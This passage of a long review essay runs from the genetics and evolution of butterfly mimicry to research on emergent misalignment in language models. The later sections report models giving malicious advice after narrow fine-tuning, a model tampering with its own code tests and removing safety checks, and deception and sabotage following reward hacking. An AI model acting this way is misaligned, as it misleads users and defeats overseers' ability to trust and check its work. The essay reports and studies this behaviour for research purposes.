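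Geography can also produce misleading associations. If banded and unbanded butterflies come from different regions, variants that differ between the regions will be associated with the band even if they don't affect it. The team corrected for relatedness and attributed some remaining associations to population structure. This is sensible, but the correction may also remove genuine modifiers that differ between the same regions, because they show the same pattern as variants that don't affect the band.

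Researchers also tend to choose species with sharply different forms, which are the easiest to cross and score and are more likely to have simple inheritance. If a mimetic pattern needed dominant alleles at five unlinked genes, a butterfly with one copy of each would pass the full set to only one in 32 of its offspring, so a population could hardly maintain two distinct morphs this way. Studying only species whose distinct morphs live together therefore favors finding control by one region of the genome. The tiger mimics are a better test in this respect, because forms that live apart could differ at many genes without constantly producing mixtures.

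Researchers have found some exceptions despite these biases. A spot near the forewing tip of *Melinaea menophilus* is associated with DNA between two other developmental genes, *Antennapedia* and *Ultrabithorax*. *Heliconius pardalinus* has the extra region on chromosome 13, and *P. dardanus* appears to use *engrailed*. Modifiers also seem to differ among the swallowtails that use *doublesex*, but Sheikh and colleagues say the modifiers are still unknown except for the candidates in *P. alphenor*.

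A comparison between species, unlike comparisons between morphs, suggests that many regulatory changes contributed to mimicry. In *Evolutionary genomic basis of mimicry diversity of Epicopeiidae moths*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight genomes to study a family of day-flying moths that resemble at least seven different kinds of butterfly and moth. They found that unusually fast changes in normally stable non-coding DNA were concentrated near many genes that shape the body. About two-thirds of the open regulatory stretches overlapped transposable elements, which may have supplied new regulatory elements. The evidence linking these changes to mimicry is indirect, because the scan did not test which ones affect the wing, and changes near developmental genes could also have altered body parts unrelated to mimicry.

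However, detection bias favours large-effect genes in general, so it cannot explain why whole-genome searches keep finding *ivory* in different species. The repeated use of the same switches is therefore probably real, but studies may have missed modifiers scattered across the genome. To search for these more fairly, researchers could cross butterflies from two regions, breed several hundred grandchildren, and measure the exact position and width of each band among those with the same alleles at *ivory* and *optix*. Any remaining inherited differences would have to come from genes elsewhere or from other variants linked to the two switches, and mapping could distinguish these.

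## Did complex mimicry arise in one step or in many?

The answer depends on what counts as a step, because a wing pattern can change suddenly even if the mutations behind it accumulated slowly. The question can be divided into how different the first mimic looked from other females, how many later mutations improved its resemblance to the model, and whether an inversion arose before, at the same time as, or after the first mimetic pattern.

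| Species | First visible change | Later changes | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P. polytes* and *P. alphenor* | Size unknown | Probably some of the new *doublesex* elements; unlinked genes for tails and the white patch; the *romulus* allele | Already in their common ancestor, with all six new elements |
| *P. dardanus* | Probably broad but rough, judging by crosses with Madagascan butterflies | Further alleles; modifiers that fit morphs to their own models | Known in *cenea*; absent from *hippocoonides*, which is also a mimic |
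| *H. numata* | Size unknown | New colour sites within P | P1 came from another species; P2 and P3 followed |

The evidence on inversions is the clearest. *Hippocoonides* is a mimic but has no inversion, and in *H. numata* some of the colour sites are probably older than any of the inversions.

If the inversion in *P. polytes* had come before all the new regulatory elements, it would have had no useful combination to protect and could have spread only by chance or through some other benefit. At least one element therefore more likely came first, as VanKuren and colleagues propose.

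There is also good evidence for many later changes. Clarke and Sheppard's crosses showed that *P. dardanus* mimics depend on unlinked modifiers to match their own models. In *P. polytes*, the *romulus* allele seems to descend from one that was already mimetic. This evidence rules out a single mutation having produced all of today's patterns in finished form, but it reveals little about the size of the first change.

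A large first change is compatible with many later ones. Suppose we score resemblance to the model from 0 for an ordinary female to 100 for a perfect mimic. One mutation might raise the score halfway, to 50, and ten later ones might add five points each. Punnett and Goldschmidt would then be right that the first change was large, and Fisher would be right that selection improved the resemblance afterwards.

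### The case for a large first change

The first change could have been large, though this is not certain. One argument for a large change is that much of the necessary wing development already existed, so a new burst of *doublesex* activity could have altered several parts of the wing at once.

The sharp difference between modern morphs is weaker evidence. Dominance and tight linkage keep intermediates rare today, whatever the first mimic looked like.

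The strongest argument for an abrupt origin is still Punnett's, that a slight likeness does not fool birds. *Multi-Allelic Major Effect Genes Interact with Minor Effect QTLs*, a study of *Heliconius erato*, describes Turner's version. Only a few distinct warning patterns exist in any one place, and a butterfly halfway between two of them may resemble neither closely enough to benefit. The study reports that colour in *H. erato* depends on a few genes of major effect and others of minor effect, as Nicholson's two stages would predict. But the sizes of these effects today do not show which mutations came first.

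### How well does a poor mimic fool birds?

Lim, Chan and Monteiro (2024), in *Pattern Matters in the Aposematic Colouration of Papilio polytes Butterflies*, put out 270 paper butterflies, each with a live mealworm attached, at three forest sites in Singapore. One third had the natural mimetic pattern of *polytes*, one third had its red and white colours swapped, and one third had the same colours rearranged into an eyespot on each hindwing.

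By the end, 57% of the butterflies with the natural pattern had survived, compared with 44% of those with swapped colours and 42% of those with eyespots. Both altered patterns did significantly worse than the natural one, but the difference between them was not significant. The right colours alone therefore did not give full protection. The experiment did not include a male-like pattern, so it cannot show whether a poor mimic survives better than a non-mimic, which is what mattered for the first mutant.

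In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) examined how protection changes with resemblance. They scanned real flies and wasps, then printed coloured models that were 25%, 50% or 75% of the way from fly to wasp. Wild great tits in a wood near Cambridge first learned that dishes with a fly on the lid contained a mealworm and dishes with a wasp were empty. The researchers then added the intermediate models, all on dishes with food.

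The birds opened the least wasp-like dishes first. After about ten days, they could tell even the best mimics from wasps, but they still opened the 75% mimics later than those at 50% or below. Protection therefore increased with resemblance, with a clear gain between 50% and 75%. Colour and size mattered more to the birds than pattern and shape. *Birds select for higher mimetic accuracy*, an experiment with spiders that resemble ants, also reports that imperfect mimics benefit from matching their models' colours.

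Poor mimics might do better in nature than they did with the great tits. A bird that opened a wasp dish lost only a little time, whereas a bird that attacks a real wasp risks a sting, so wild birds have more reason to be cautious. Taylor and colleagues also found that crab spiders and mantises were worse than the great tits at telling mimics from wasps. But because every printed insect was in plain view, the great tit experiment measured only the benefit of resembling a wasp, not what a camouflaged insect would lose by becoming conspicuous.

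### The valley between two modern mimics

Biologists often picture survival as a landscape, with well-protected patterns on peaks and poorly protected ones in the valleys between them. In *Crossing fitness valleys* (2016), Mónica Arias and colleagues measured such a valley in *H. numata* at eight sites in northern Peru.

The team made 5,360 artificial butterflies with printed paper wings and soft wax bodies, and placed them along forest trails in groups of five. Each group contained dummies of two local morphs, an intermediate between them, an *H. numata* morph from elsewhere and a camouflaged, edible butterfly of another species. The intermediate patterns came from real butterflies bred by crossing the two local morphs. After three days, the researchers collected the dummies and counted those with marks from beaks or vertebrate jaws.

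They recovered 98.4% of the dummies and recorded 268 attacks. The intermediates received an average of 14.2 attacks across the five combinations of morphs they tested. The approximate attack rates below are derived from these figures and the team's statistical comparisons.

| Type of dummy | Attacked within three days |
|---|---|
| Local morph | 3.4% |
| Camouflaged butterfly | 4.5% |
| Intermediate | 6.7% |
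| Unfamiliar morph | 7.4% |

Predators attacked intermediates about twice as often as local morphs, and about as often as the unfamiliar morph. At these rates, 71% of local morphs and 50% of intermediates would escape attack for 30 days. These figures roughly indicate the depth of the fitness valley, although real butterflies can fly away and a bird may release one that tastes bad.

Considered separately, only two of the five intermediates suffered significantly more attacks than the local morph they most resembled. Two others showed a similar but statistically insignificant difference, and the fifth showed none, perhaps because the team tested it where highland and lowland morphs mix. The researchers also chose the most intermediate-looking butterfly from each type of cross. In the wild, dominance makes most butterflies with two different alleles look much like one of the local morphs, so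 few of them fall into the deepest part of the valley.

Intermediates did better if they closely resembled the dominant local morph, at least when the team accounted for how birds see colour. Measurements of pattern alone did not predict the attacks. For example, one intermediate differed from a local morph mainly by a yellow forewing band, which covers little of the wing but contrasts strongly with black. Intermediates also did better if the two local morphs resembled each other. Both trends come from only eight comparisons, but they suggest the valley has sloping sides and is shallower between similar patterns. A species that already has one mimetic pattern might therefore evolve a second, similar one through fairly small changes.

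But the ancestor of a Batesian mimic faced a different fitness valley from the intermediates in Peru, which were competing with two well-protected morphs. The first mimic only had to survive better than an ordinary female with no such protection. An intermediate between two mimics also mixes two warning patterns, which may confuse a bird that knows both, whereas the first mimic would have mixed one warning pattern with the pattern of an ordinary female. The ancestor of *H. numata* is also a poor guide to how Batesian mimicry began, because it was probably distasteful and already had a warning pattern. The twofold difference in attacks helps explain why selection favours dominance and low recombination now, but it doesn't estimate how hard it was for mimicry to begin.

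### When does a crude mimic survive better?

A new mimic gains some protection from looking like the model, but may become easier to see. Let b be the number of attacks per hundred butterflies that the resemblance prevents, and c the number that the loss of concealment adds. The new pattern spreads only if

b > c.

The Peruvian experiment gives rough estimates of both numbers. The unfamiliar morph, which was conspicuous but unprotected, suffered 7.4 attacks per hundred, compared with 4.5 for the camouflaged butterfly, so c was about 2.9. Local morphs suffered 3.4, so familiarity prevented about 4.0 attacks per hundred. For intermediates, familiarity prevented only about 0.7.

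By this estimate, an intermediate would do worse than a camouflaged butterfly and a full mimic would do better, but only the first difference was statistically significant. The camouflaged butterfly also belonged to another species, and the team placed the dummies, where possible, in the sunny gaps where *Heliconius* butterflies fly. A camouflaged butterfly might be harder to find in its usual resting place, which would make c larger.

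To see how the size of the first change matters, let R be the first mutant's resemblance to the model, from 0 to 1, and suppose that

b = 4R².

The 4 comes from the estimate above. The square is an assumption that makes protection grow slowly at first and faster as the match improves, which is broadly consistent with how the great tits behaved. The table compares a high penalty for conspicuousness with a low one.

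| Resemblance of the first mutant | Protection b | Net benefit if c = 3 | Net benefit if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −2.75 | −0.75 |
| 50% | 1.00 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 75% | 2.25 | −0.75 | +1.25 |
| 100% | 4.00 | +1.00 | +3.00 |

If c is 3, the first mutant needs a resemblance of about 87%, which is close to that of Punnett's finished mimic. If c is 1, anything above 50% is enough. If the new pattern is no easier to see than the old one, even a slight resemblance helps, and mimicry can evolve by Fisher's small steps from the beginning.

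The table's figures apply if the mutant suffers the full disadvantage of lost concealment at once. If concealment instead declines in proportion to resemblance, the disadvantage is cR, and the mutant needs a resemblance of only c/4, which is 75% for the high value of c and 25% for the low one.

The case for a large first step therefore depends heavily on how well hidden the ancestor was. In *P. polytes*, the first mimic may have been little easier to see than its ancestor, since Zhang and colleagues found mimetic and male-like females equally noticeable against leaf litter. But they tested modern mimics, which may differ from the first one.

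Small improvements evolve much more easily once a large first step has produced a crude mimic. If the first visible change brings the full increase in attacks from being conspicuous (c = 1), a mutation that raises resemblance from 0 to 10% is harmful, because it prevents 0.04 attacks but adds one. A butterfly with 60% resemblance is already conspicuous, so a mutation that raises resemblance to 70% adds no attacks and prevents a further 0.52.

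The first mimic also benefits from being rare. In the experiment with ants and spiders, birds became more willing to attack ants after a day of encountering edible mimics. A single mutant would hardly have this effect, so b should be greatest when the pattern first appears.

### Why an indispensable part may once have been optional

Today's mimetic allele in *P. alphenor* fails if it loses any one of four new *doublesex* elements. An allele with only one of them would therefore seem useless, and selection for mimicry could not have favoured it.

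The biochemist Michael Behe has used the same reasoning to argue that gradual evolution cannot directly produce a system that fails when it loses any part. The geneticist Hermann Muller had answered this argument decades earlier in *Genetic Variability, Twin Hybrids and Constant Hybrids* (1918), where he wrote that many features were "originally merely an asset" and became necessary only after other features had changed to depend on them.

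TalkOrigins, a website that quotes Muller's passage, illustrates the point with a bridge made of three stones in a row. A builder lays a long flat stone across the top, though the bridge does not need it. The builder then removes the middle stone, which makes the flat one essential. The bridge was usable at every stage, but removing any of the remaining stones would now destroy it.

Researchers have traced this process in influenza. *Pleiotropic mutational effects on function and stability constrain the antigenic evolution* describes a mutation that appeared in 2020 in the protein the virus uses to enter cells, then spread through one type of human influenza. Earlier viruses could enter cells without the mutation, but reversing it in a later strain severely impairs entry because two other changes in the protein work well only alongside it. *Layered entrenchment maintains essentiality in the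 evolution of Form I Rubisco complexes* gives a similar explanation for how protein complexes come to depend on several parts. A new part joins while the complex can still work without it, and the complex later loses that ability.

The same could have happened to *doublesex*. In the feedback equation for *P. polytes*, with the same invented value for basic production, the burst starts only if the feedback strength exceeds about 2.6. Suppose the old elements once gave a strength of 2.0, the first new element added 1.0, and three more added 0.5 each. The old elements could then have weakened to 0.5 without stopping the burst.

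| Stage | Old elements | New elements | Total strength | Final amount of protein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mimicry | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| First new element arrives | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.75 |
| Three more arrive | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.38 |
| Old elements weaken | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.75 |
| A deletion removes the first new element | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| Or a deletion removes one of the other three | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.17 |

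In this history, the first element was enough to start the burst by itself, but today's allele needs all four. Deleting them one at a time would therefore give the result that VanKuren and colleagues found.

Muller's argument shows only that such a history is possible, not that the first element of *doublesex* affected the wing or that the effect was useful. The argument also requires a later change that made the allele depend on the newer elements, and nobody has identified one. VanKuren and colleagues allow that changes in the old elements may have contributed to mimicry, which would fit the argument.

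The deletions also do not show that each later element was beneficial when it arrived. VanKuren and colleagues describe the elements as conditionally advantageous, meaning that each helps only in combination with the others. But a later element could have spread because it improved the pattern, or because it happened to be on the same chromosome as an element that did, and it could have become necessary only afterward.

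### Putting the new elements into the old allele

The most direct test among the experiments that VanKuren and colleagues propose would be to insert the new elements into the ancestral *doublesex* allele. Deleting several elements at once would probably reveal less, because losing one already makes the wing male-like.

The four elements known to be necessary can be present or absent in 16 combinations. Researchers could first test the unaltered allele, then add each element alone and all four together, and later test the six pairs and four sets of three. They should put each element in the position it occupies in the mimetic allele, allowing for the inversion. As a control, they should insert unrelated DNA of the same length in other butterflies. For each combination, they would measure *doublesex* activity two days after the pupa forms, when the burst normally peaks, and photograph the adult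 wing.

Four elements could arrive one at a time in 24 different orders. The experiment would show whether the pattern improves at every step in any of them. An increase in *doublesex* activity would not be enough, because selection acts on what birds see. The researchers would therefore need to print the resulting patterns and expose them to wild birds alongside ordinary male-like and mimetic ones. If a crude pattern survived better than the male-like one, b would be greater than c for that pattern in present conditions.

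The choice of butterfly also matters because *P. alphenor* already has modifiers that respond to the mimetic allele. One added element might therefore produce a better mimic in that species than it did originally. *P. protenor* would be a better stand-in for the ancestor because it has no mimetic form and lacks the inversion. If the same insertion produced a good likeness in *P. alphenor* but only a rough one in *P. protenor*, that would support Fisher's view that later changes elsewhere in the genome improved the first mimic.

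If one element alone produced a rough but protective pattern, Muller's explanation would fit well, and the first step would have been large. If protection required two or more elements, mimicry would have needed either earlier changes that selection for the pattern could not have favoured, or a rearrangement that introduced several elements at once.

A lack of effect from single elements would be harder to interpret than a visible change. The ancestral allele has also kept evolving, and in the feedback example the first element works only if the old elements still have their original strength. The new elements may also have changed since they arrived. Researchers could compare related species to help reconstruct earlier versions of the old elements, then repeat the insertions with those. If the wing stayed male-like even with all four elements, the next candidates to test would be the remaining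 new elements and the other differences inside the inversion.

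## Can a small parameter change make a neural network broadly deceptive?

Researchers can make one small change to a neural network and observe the result, an experiment that has not yet been done on the original version of *doublesex*. Since early 2025, they have found that a small change can make a language model give harmful answers on many subjects. It is less clear whether a small change can make the model broadly deceptive, because the experiments with the smallest changes did not test for deception.

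### What a rank-one update changes

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions of them. Most are arranged in rectangular tables called matrices. As the network processes text, each matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and the numbers in these lists are called activations. Activations vary with the text, whereas the weights change only in training.

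Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It can adjust every weight, but *LoRA* (2021) introduced a method that uses fewer computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them, called an adapter. The simplest adapter is a rank-one update, the product of one column of numbers and one row. If the column is (1, 2) and the row is (3, 0, 1), the update adds 3, 0 and 1 to the first row of weights and 6, 0 and 2 to the second.

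For a matrix with d outputs and k inputs, the column has d numbers and the row has k, so a rank-one update trains d + k numbers but can change all d × k weights. If a matrix had 5,000 outputs and 14,000 inputs, 19,000 trained numbers would determine the changes to 70 million weights. Those 19,000 numbers are a tiny share of a large model's parameters, but far more than one. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Low Can You Go* that rank-one adapters throughout a model with seven billion parameters still add up to millions of trained numbers.

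If x is the list of numbers entering the matrix W, u is the trained column and v is the trained row, the output becomes

Wx + c(v · x)u.

Here v · x is a single number that measures how closely the input matches v, and c is a fixed scale. The adapter always adds the same pattern, u, in an amount that depends on the input, so it can push the activations along only one line. Any complicated change in behaviour has to come from how the rest of the network responds.

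### Harmful answers after narrow training

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to ordinary questions after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. They named the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* later published the work. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training set had 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Fine-tuning on matched control data did not have this effect.

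Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on these answers and asked them 44 questions, including what they would do as ruler of the world. Another model counted the responses that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. One model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

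Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, and the correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The effect was just as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the loss of that training cannot be the whole explanation.

Other results make the boundary between good and bad data less clear. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public website. The answers readers rated lowest caused broad misalignment, but the highest-rated answers also caused some. Wang and colleagues saw little misalignment after training on human-written data unless the model had also become slightly incoherent.

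The misalignment is also uneven across behaviours. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a model can answer open-ended questions badly but still refuse direct requests for harmful help. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of behaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed.

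### One adapter and one shared direction

In June 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues looked for the simplest setting that produces emergent misalignment. According to Wang and colleagues, a single rank-one adapter on one matrix was enough. Turner's team also found that a model with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers remained coherent. That rate may not apply to the single adapter.

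Anna Soligo and colleagues then studied what such training changes inside the network. They averaged a misaligned model's activations over its harmful answers, did the same for its acceptable ones, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the activations. Adding this pattern to an ordinary model's activations made it misaligned. Removing it made several misaligned models safer, even though they had been trained on different data.

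Different fine-tunes therefore produce a similar internal change, but they may do so through different components of the network. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) treats this as an open question.

Later work by Soligo's team, which Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues cite, may help explain why training on bad financial advice affects answers on other subjects. The team found that the general solution is easier to reach than one limited to the training subject. The equation for the rank-one adapter suggests a possible reason. An adapter that gives bad advice only about money needs a v that matches financial questions and nothing else. An adapter that pushes towards bad advice on any question can have a less selective v, and it fits the training examples just as well because they are all about money. Soligo's team did reach narrow solutions by adding a penalty for changes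 in the model's output probabilities.

### Features that existed before the fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues searched for the internal change with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Each feature has its own direction. They trained it on activations from part of GPT-4o's pre-training data, the general text the model learned from before any fine-tuning, so the autoencoder's 2.1 million features reflect patterns in that text.

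The researchers compared activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and picked the 1,000 features that had increased most. They tested these features by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original GPT-4o misaligned and subtracting them made the misaligned models safer.

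The team called the most effective one a "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it is most active in speech by morally questionable characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm or satire. The proposed explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its pre-training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

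Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues caution that explanations based on personas may be more correlational than mechanistic. The steering results are stronger evidence than a correlation, since changing the feature changed the behaviour. But "persona" is still a label people gave to a direction after reading examples of text that activates it.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that some features also become less active in misaligned models, and that raising them again can restore normal behaviour. Many of the features that were best at this did little to make the original model misaligned when researchers lowered them, so the change does not work like a single on-off switch.

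Two other results suggest that the capacity for these answers was already present. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training strengthens those that score well. A score contains far less information than a written example, so the training could hardly have taught the model a whole character from scratch.

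*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put eight bad answers about finance or sport into the prompt and changed no parameters. About a third of the scored answers to 64 test questions were misaligned when the prompt presented the bad answers as demonstrations of how to answer, compared with about 1% when it presented the same content as documents.

The change is small in the sense that, once researchers have found the right direction, a single number, the strength of the steering, controls how misaligned the model becomes. They could make the change permanent by adding that direction, at a fixed strength, to the model's parameters. But the direction itself consists of many numbers, and its effect depends on the billions of weights that process it afterwards.

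### How sudden is the change?

Turner's team reported an abrupt transition during the training of rank-one adapters. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the adapter learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. The same work cites a later analysis by Arnold and Lörch, in which behaviour changed well after the peak in the gradient, which is used to adjust the weights during training.

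Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this with one rank-one adapter and risky financial advice. The model did become misaligned. The adapter's direction changed sharply at about step 200, but the researchers saw no matching change in behaviour, and the turn did not recur when they repeated the training in later phases. This is weaker evidence against Turner's team than it appears, because the paper compares the turn in the rank-one adapter with behaviour scores from a much larger adapter.

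Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose smoothly as the error on the training examples fell. Misalignment could still rise suddenly during training, because the error itself can fall suddenly.

Scoring can also make a gradual change look abrupt. A judge, usually another language model, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) sets out the common rule that an answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. Suppose all the answers are coherent and their alignment scores follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds of them within ten points of the average.

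| Average alignment score | Answers that count as misaligned |
|---|---|
| 70 | 0.003% |
| 60 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 40 | 16% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 20 | 84% |

The average falls by the same amount in each row, but the reported rate stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023 about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Rao and colleagues recount that the jump becomes a steady increase with a smoother measure.

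The cut-off does not always create a jump. If every answer scores either 90 or 10, the misaligned share rises in proportion to the fall in the average score. A model that usually answers normally but occasionally suggests robbing a bank may be closer to this case. Researchers could check this by publishing the full spread of scores at each stage of training. The cut-off also cannot explain a sudden turn in the adapter, because researchers measure that turn without using the judge's scores.

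Wang and colleagues found that bad training data can change a model internally without making its answers visibly misaligned. When 5% of the training answers were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became visible only when 25% of the answers were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. A test that counts only clearly harmful answers can therefore miss the early part of the change.

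### Can a handful of numbers do it?

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank an adapter far below the size of a rank-one adapter. Their method fixes a few patterns of change for each weight matrix in advance and trains only the strength of each pattern, sharing these strengths across the whole network. When only one number is trained, changing it shifts an enormous number of weights together.

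Training just 13 parameters raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths problems from 76% to 91%, and training only one raised it by about four percentage points. The starting accuracy seems to depend heavily on how the test is run, because a table in the same paper lists the model at 88.2% before this training. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised the average score across six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion.

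The method worked much better with reinforcement learning than with training on written examples, which required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Neither Morris and colleagues nor Kulkarni and colleagues, who tested the method on more models, measured harmful or deceptive behaviour, but a similar experiment could. Researchers would train one parameter in a contained setting where false answers earn a higher score, then set it to many values between zero and its trained value. Measuring honesty at each value would show whether honesty changes gradually or abruptly.

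*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to write. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rises about a thousandfold. In one such model, Llama-7B, removing thousands of other unusually large weights did far less damage. *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs* (Qin et al., 2026) reports similar damage after switching off three to ten neurons.

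But even if a model cannot write without a particular weight, that weight does not produce the ability on its own. Similarly, if deleting a genetic element removes a mimetic pattern, this does not show that the element alone created the pattern. A model that produces nonsense is also no closer to deceiving anyone, because deception needs intact language.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tested whether changing super weights is also a good way to teach a model something new. Removing two of these weights from the small model OLMo-1B cut its score on a science quiz from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then trained the model for the quiz in several ways.

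| What they trained in OLMo-1B | Trained numbers | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.7% |
| Only the super weights | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| Randomly chosen weights in the same matrices | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| A low-rank adapter on the same matrices | 1.31 million | 68.8% |

Training only the most critical weights ruined the model, while training ordinary ones improved it slightly. The result for randomly chosen weights comes from a single run, so it needs repeating. Still, this is good evidence that a weight's importance to a model is a poor guide to how much a useful change to it could achieve.

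Subramanian and colleagues also say that not all models have super weights. That claim is less secure because, in the five models where removal did no harm, they had picked the largest weights, whereas the original method is to find weights that cause activation spikes.

### Harmful answers, lies and strategic deception

Most examples of emergent misalignment are not deception in the ordinary sense, because the answers are openly harmful, as when a model tells a user to rob a bank. Subtly wrong health advice is closer to deception, because it can mislead a reader who trusts it. But to call it a lie, researchers would need evidence that the model had the correct information and stated something else.

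To deceive strategically, a model would have to mislead people in order to achieve something, keep its story consistent, and behave differently when it is likely to be caught. This ability could emerge abruptly even if the underlying skill improved gradually. If a cover story needs ten consistent answers, raising the model's chance of getting each one right from 90% to 99% raises the chance that all ten are consistent from 35% to 90%.

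The evidence closest to deception comes from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rather than doing the task. Wang and colleagues studied a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to tamper with the tests for its own code. By the end of training, it cheated about 80% of the time, while a comparison model trained on the same kind of tasks with a stricter grader almost never did. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating.

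Both cheating models scored 0% on the 44 questions that had revealed emergent misalignment. But on other tests, both more often gave confident answers that required tools they did not have, and more often removed safety checks when this helped them complete a task. GPT-4o also invented more facts about events after its training data ended. In o3-mini, the false answers about tools became more common as training continued, but rarer in the comparison model.

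These tests measure false statements and sabotage more directly than the 44 questions do. But a model that answers confidently without the tool it needs could be guessing badly rather than lying, and one that removes a safety check to finish a task faster isn't necessarily hiding anything.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that after a model learned to cheat on coding tasks, it also showed deception and sabotage in tests.

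| Study | What changed | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | Fine-tuning on insecure code | Malicious answers to unrelated questions |
| Edward Turner and colleagues | One rank-one adapter | Answers that a judge scored as harmful |
| Soligo and colleagues | One direction in the activations | Answers that a judge scored as harmful |
| Wang and colleagues, bad advice | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or steering | Malicious intent; promotion of illegal or unethical acts |
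| Wang and colleagues, cheating | Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on coding tasks | False answers about tools; removal of safety checks; invented facts |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Training in which the model learned to cheat | Deception and sabotage |
| Morris and colleagues | As few as one trained number | Accuracy in maths |

The smallest parameter changes and the most direct tests for deception come from different experiments. Researchers could combine them by training a single rank-one adapter on examples of cheating and then giving the model the same tests for false statements and sabotage. They would also need to check whether the model had the correct information, and whether it lied more when it had something to gain and less when it expected to be caught.

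### How easily can training undo it?

Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that training on insecure code had made misaligned and fine-tuned it again, either on secure code or on correct health advice. After 35 training steps of four examples each, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. The insecure coding was harder to remove, and at the end of the retraining, the model given health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one given secure code.

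Rao and colleagues at first saw an even faster recovery. Forty examples of safe financial advice removed most of the misalignment, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misaligned again. Wang and colleagues used different data and a different model, so their result may not have the same problem, but repeating their experiment with answers of matched length would be a useful check.

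Preventing the change may be more reliable than reversing it. The stricter grader almost eliminated cheating in o3-mini, and activity in the toxic persona feature can be a warning sign while ordinary tests still detect nothing. The feature was also more active in the GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat, even though that model scored 0% on the main test. But researchers had chosen this feature because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for. Wang and colleagues say they do not know how well the method would identify the causes of misbehaviour nobody had anticipated.

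## How much can butterfly genetics tell us about neural networks?

A common mathematical model of gene regulation has the same form as a simple neural network. Each unit takes signals from other units, multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results and becomes active if the total is high enough. In a neural network, the units are artificial neurons and training sets the weights. In a gene network, the units are genes, and a weight describes how strongly one gene's product raises or lowers another gene's activity. A mutation in a cis-regulatory element can change this weight. The new elements of *doublesex* probably did so by strengthening the gene's response to its own protein.

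*The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and “Developmental Memory”* (Watson, Wagner and colleagues, 2014) found that natural selection can store several patterns of gene activity in these weights, and that the network can later rebuild a whole pattern from part of it. *How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) argued more broadly that past selection can steer later change in useful directions, even though selection has no foresight.

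### How weights store a pattern

The standard comparison is with the Hopfield network, in which each unit is either +1 or −1. *On stability and associative recall of memories in attractor neural networks* gives the rule for storing patterns, which raises the weight between two units if they have the same state in a pattern and lowers it if their states differ. Suppose four units store the pattern + − + −. If the fourth unit flips to +, each of the other three sends it a signal of −1, and the total of −3 flips it back. The weights also keep the opposite pattern, − + − +, stable, because reversing every unit does not change which units agree.

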